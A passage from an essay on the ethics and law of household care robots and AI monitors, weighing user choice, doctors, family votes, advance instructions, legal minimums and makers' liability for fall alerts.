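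*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) offers makers a way to answer both complaints. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must use their power over another person's affairs in that person's interest. Lange argues that developers of assistants that people use for months are in a similar position. They control when the assistant intervenes and what it remembers, and users can't check these choices. They also invite users to rely on the assistant by designing it to seem attentive and concerned. Lange concludes that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if nobody comes to harm.

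Whoever has control has the duties, so a care agency that set a monitor's threshold would share them. Disclaiming the duties in a contract doesn't remove them, which would matter for Sensi's customers. But this is an ethical argument that a court might not accept. Lange also leaves conflicts between users for later work, and these are common in a home with several occupants.

Professionals can estimate risks, and a regulator can discipline them if they abuse their position. But they aren't trained to judge whether a risk is worth taking for a particular person, which is the flaw in letting a doctor make all five entries for the Andersons' medication robot. The best solution is to limit the doctor's role to explaining the risk and, if there is real doubt, assessing the patient's capacity to decide, and then to let the patient choose.

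The state can make rules that bind everyone else, including a violent husband and a maker that profits from alerts. It also has the best claim to decide about danger to neighbours. But a law applies the same rule to millions of different people, as China's draft did when it singled out older users for alerts. Legislators can limit this problem by setting minimum standards and leaving the rest to choice. Gabriel and Keeling quote Sam Altman, who similarly wanted society to set broad bounds and users to choose within them.

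### How much control people want

Not everyone wants to make all these decisions. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots. Participants watched a 90-second video of a real robot, Stretch, and read about four ways of controlling it. For each one, they rated six statements on topics such as control, predictability and responsibility. The researchers averaged these ratings to measure sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. The table shows the ratings predicted by their statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last figure is the sum of the published coefficients.

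| How the robot works | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts on its own | 2.5 |
| The maker programs it, and it acts on its own | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Participants apparently minded a stranger controlling the robot more than the robot acting on its own. For someone who fully trusts the remote professional, the last figure rises to 2.6, about the same as for the robot the user has taught. This is relevant to products such as NEO, which company employees sometimes control.

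Participants then ranked the four robots for eight tasks, two of which the researchers dropped because people had misunderstood them. Preferences changed with the risk:

- For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred a robot that acts on its own, whether the maker or the user had programmed it.
- For feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother, they most often wanted to steer the robot themselves. They disagreed about the next best option, and 43 per cent ranked the robot they had taught above the one a professional steers.
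- For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly chose to steer it themselves and put the maker-programmed robot last.

They also wanted to be more involved when a robot helped than when a person did.

This small survey covered people aged 18 to 34 at an American university who had not used the robots they rated. Some doubted they could steer one well, and an older person with a tremor might doubt it more. Yang and colleagues recommend studying people with physical disabilities, whose answers matter most for care robots.

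The survey also asked only the person in control. It did not ask the mother at the board game or the child with allergies who they would want in control. Only the medication task put the participant's own health at risk, so a wish to keep control of a risky task can be a wish to control somebody else's care, as in the case of Louis and his daughters-in-law.

Yang and colleagues borrow the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for a robot that acts in ways meant to benefit users who may not know or accept its objective. The term is useful because it covers help that the user never refused. For example, a man whose robot quietly serves him smaller portions hasn't objected, but he might be furious if he found out. Read literally, though, the definition also covers a robot that straightens a rug without mentioning it. A reasonable test is whether the person would object if told the purpose.

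### Settings, and who changes them

Adjustable settings are the simplest way to put Millar's advice into practice. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025), a review of household automation, recommends detailed consent and strong override controls so that people can decide what they hand over to a machine and take it back. It also finds that most research on consent for systems that act on their own remains theoretical.

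Concrete questions, such as "If you fall and tell me you're fine, should I tell anyone?", would work better than a slider from "freedom" to "safety". Few people can produce the abstract ranking of values that the Jiminy system required, and a robot's planning model may not follow such a ranking anyway. A maker could ask four or five concrete questions at set-up, covering falls, recordings, refusals and visitors, and repeat them once a year.

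Whoever has the password has more power over the settings than the occupant who answers the system's questions. If a son can change his mother's answer from his phone, her choice lasts only until he disagrees with it. Each occupant therefore needs their own access, and when a setting changes, the system should announce it in the room affected.

### Instructions to a later self

A man in the early stages of dementia might tell his system to call his daughter if he tries to go out at night. Two years later he stands at the door at 2 a.m. and shouts at the system not to call anyone. If he still has the capacity to decide, his present wish cancels the instruction, but the case is difficult if he has lost that capacity.

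Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that what a person wished before dementia should prevail over what he wishes now, because the earlier wish expresses his view of how his life as a whole ought to go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that people with dementia still have experiences and preferences, and that others should not sacrifice these to the plans of someone who could not foresee what the illness would be like. Dworkin's argument is persuasive about values a man has held for decades, but Dresser's is stronger when he is frightened now, since a memory of his former principles will not comfort him.

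A household system can often avoid choosing between the man's earlier instruction and his present wishes. Ringing the daughter follows the instruction and leaves him free to move, so the system can do it despite his shouting. Locking the door would use his earlier words to confine him while he protests, and no machine should do that without a person there. Conversely, if he once told the system never to call for help but now lies on the floor asking for it, the system should call.

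English law offers a partial model. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult can refuse a medical treatment in advance, and the refusal binds doctors if it is valid and fits the circumstances. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. An instruction about doors or telephone calls falls outside these provisions, so it would count only as evidence of what the man wanted. Makers could still require the same formalities for the riskiest settings, which would also give him a reason to reconsider.

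### When patient and doctor must agree

A joint decision is harder to defend as a fair compromise when the two sides disagree. I.M. Matters (2008) describes a 78-year-old man with heart failure whose new defibrillator had shocked him repeatedly, each time for good medical reasons. He said the shocks had made him a "nervous wreck", and he preferred the risk of dying without them. His son supported him. The cardiologist expected a change in medication to solve the problem and compared switching the device off to euthanasia.

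A doctor should contribute the prediction about medication, because the man might decide to wait a week if he believed it. The comparison with euthanasia is a moral opinion, on which a cardiologist has no special authority. Medical ethics generally allows competent patients to refuse treatment that keeps them alive. But if the man and the doctor must both agree before anyone changes a setting, the doctor has a veto and the device stays on.

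Delay can have the same effect. In *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, Pullman and Hodgkinson describe a competent patient who wanted his defibrillator removed, although it had saved his life at least twice. His doctors warned that without it he would almost certainly suffer a potentially lethal episode within two years. The ethics consultation lasted more than eight months, over a third of those two years. Some of the caution is understandable, because removal requires an operation and a surgeon willing to perform it. Turning off a fall alert doesn't require surgery, so a deadline of a week or two would give a doctor enough time to explain the risks.

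### Votes and unequal claims

Suppose a family votes three to one to put a microphone in the grandmother's bedroom. The three who voted for it gain some reassurance, and she loses her privacy. An equal vote is unfair here because her claim to decide about her own bedroom is much stronger than theirs. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength.

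Votes suit shared matters that affect everyone about equally, such as when the robot vacuums, but a fixed majority can win every time. If three people want silence in the evening and one wants a clean floor before his night shift, he loses every vote. The talk's title recommends some randomness in such decisions. With a weighted lottery, the night worker would get his way on about one evening in four, and a rota would do the same more predictably.

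### Minimum standards and appeals

Under a system of legal minimums, the law sets protections that no setting can remove, and occupants choose the rest. California's rules for chatbots already work partly this way. For household AI, a legislature might require a working off switch and a notice of who receives alerts, and ban secret recording. These rules would protect occupants from whoever bought the system as well as from its maker.

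Whether an occupant can waive a minimum should depend on whom it protects. She shouldn't be able to disable a gas alarm that protects the neighbours. Fall alerts protect only her, so forcing her to accept them would be hard paternalism.

These mechanisms are of little use to an occupant who can't find out about a change or challenge it. The table suggests ways each could tell occupants about changes and let them challenge them.

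| Mechanism | Who can change it | Who hears about a change | How an occupant appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable settings | The occupant whom the setting affects | Everyone in the rooms concerned | She restores her last choice, which stands while someone outside the family reviews it |
| Advance instructions | The occupant, while he has capacity | The people he has named | Any clear objection brings a visit from one of them before a restriction continues |
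| Joint setting | Patient and doctor, or the patient alone after a deadline | The care team, and relatives if the patient agrees | He asks for a second doctor, who must answer before the deadline |
| Household vote | Anyone at home can call a new vote | Everyone at home, including children | She can veto decisions about her own room, body and messages |
| Legal minimum | The legislature, with occupants choosing above it | The public, and occupants at set-up | She complains to a regulator or goes to court |

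Courts and regulators are slow, so the arrangement in the last row works only if she can switch off the disputed function until they decide, unless that function protects other people.

### Blame for an unreported fall

A maker may ignore the occupant's choice for fear of a lawsuit. If a man dies after a fall, his family can sue, and they may have a log showing that the system detected the fall and called nobody. He would have little harm to show a court if the system had instead told his daughter about a stumble he wanted to keep private. In English and American law, strangers generally have no duty to rescue one another, but someone who takes on responsibility for another person's safety may acquire one. A company that sells a fall monitor has arguably taken on that responsibility.

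An invented example shows how strongly this favours alerts. Suppose that a missed emergency costs the maker $100,000 in damages and an unnecessary alert costs it $1 in staff time. If *p* is the probability of a real emergency, alerting is cheaper for the maker when

100,000*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

so it pays to alert whenever *p* is above about 1 in 100,000. If the maker also had to pay the occupant $99 for each unnecessary alert, the cost would be $100 and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,000. The danger to the occupant is the same in both versions. The maker was alerting at the lower threshold because somebody else bore most of the cost of a false alarm.

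Fear of blame can also make a company promise less. It may leave out fall detection, or advertise alerts while stating in its contract that the product is not an emergency system, as Sensi does. Removing liability altogether would make this worse, because the company would have little financial reason to fix a monitor that misses falls.

A 2026 commentary in the overseas edition of the Chinese newspaper People's Daily, *给“机器人进家”多点耐心*, argued that responsibility for unreported falls and delayed calls for help should be settled in advance, and mentioned insurance as one way to reduce the cost of early mistakes. It also called for an off switch, human takeover and the informed consent of relatives or guardians. Relatives' consent might protect a maker from the people most likely to sue, but it can't replace the consent of an older occupant who is able to decide.

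Four rules could make the incentives more even:

1. A maker is not liable for staying silent if an occupant with capacity chose silence after a plain explanation and the system did as he asked.
2. This protection ends if he asks for help or stops responding, unless he explicitly covered that situation.
3. A maker pays the occupant a modest fixed sum for an alert that breaks his instructions, unless there was good evidence of an emergency.
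4. Makers publish how many falls their systems miss and how many unnecessary alerts they send.

The first rule would tempt makers to persuade customers to turn alerts off, because that is cheaper than running a good alert service. Consent buried in the terms of sale should therefore not count, and neither should a buyer's consent on the occupant's behalf. For the riskiest choices, a nurse or adviser whom the maker doesn't pay could explain the setting and witness the occupant's decision. Some families would find this tiresome, but an hour of the adviser's time would cost little compared with a $20,000 robot.
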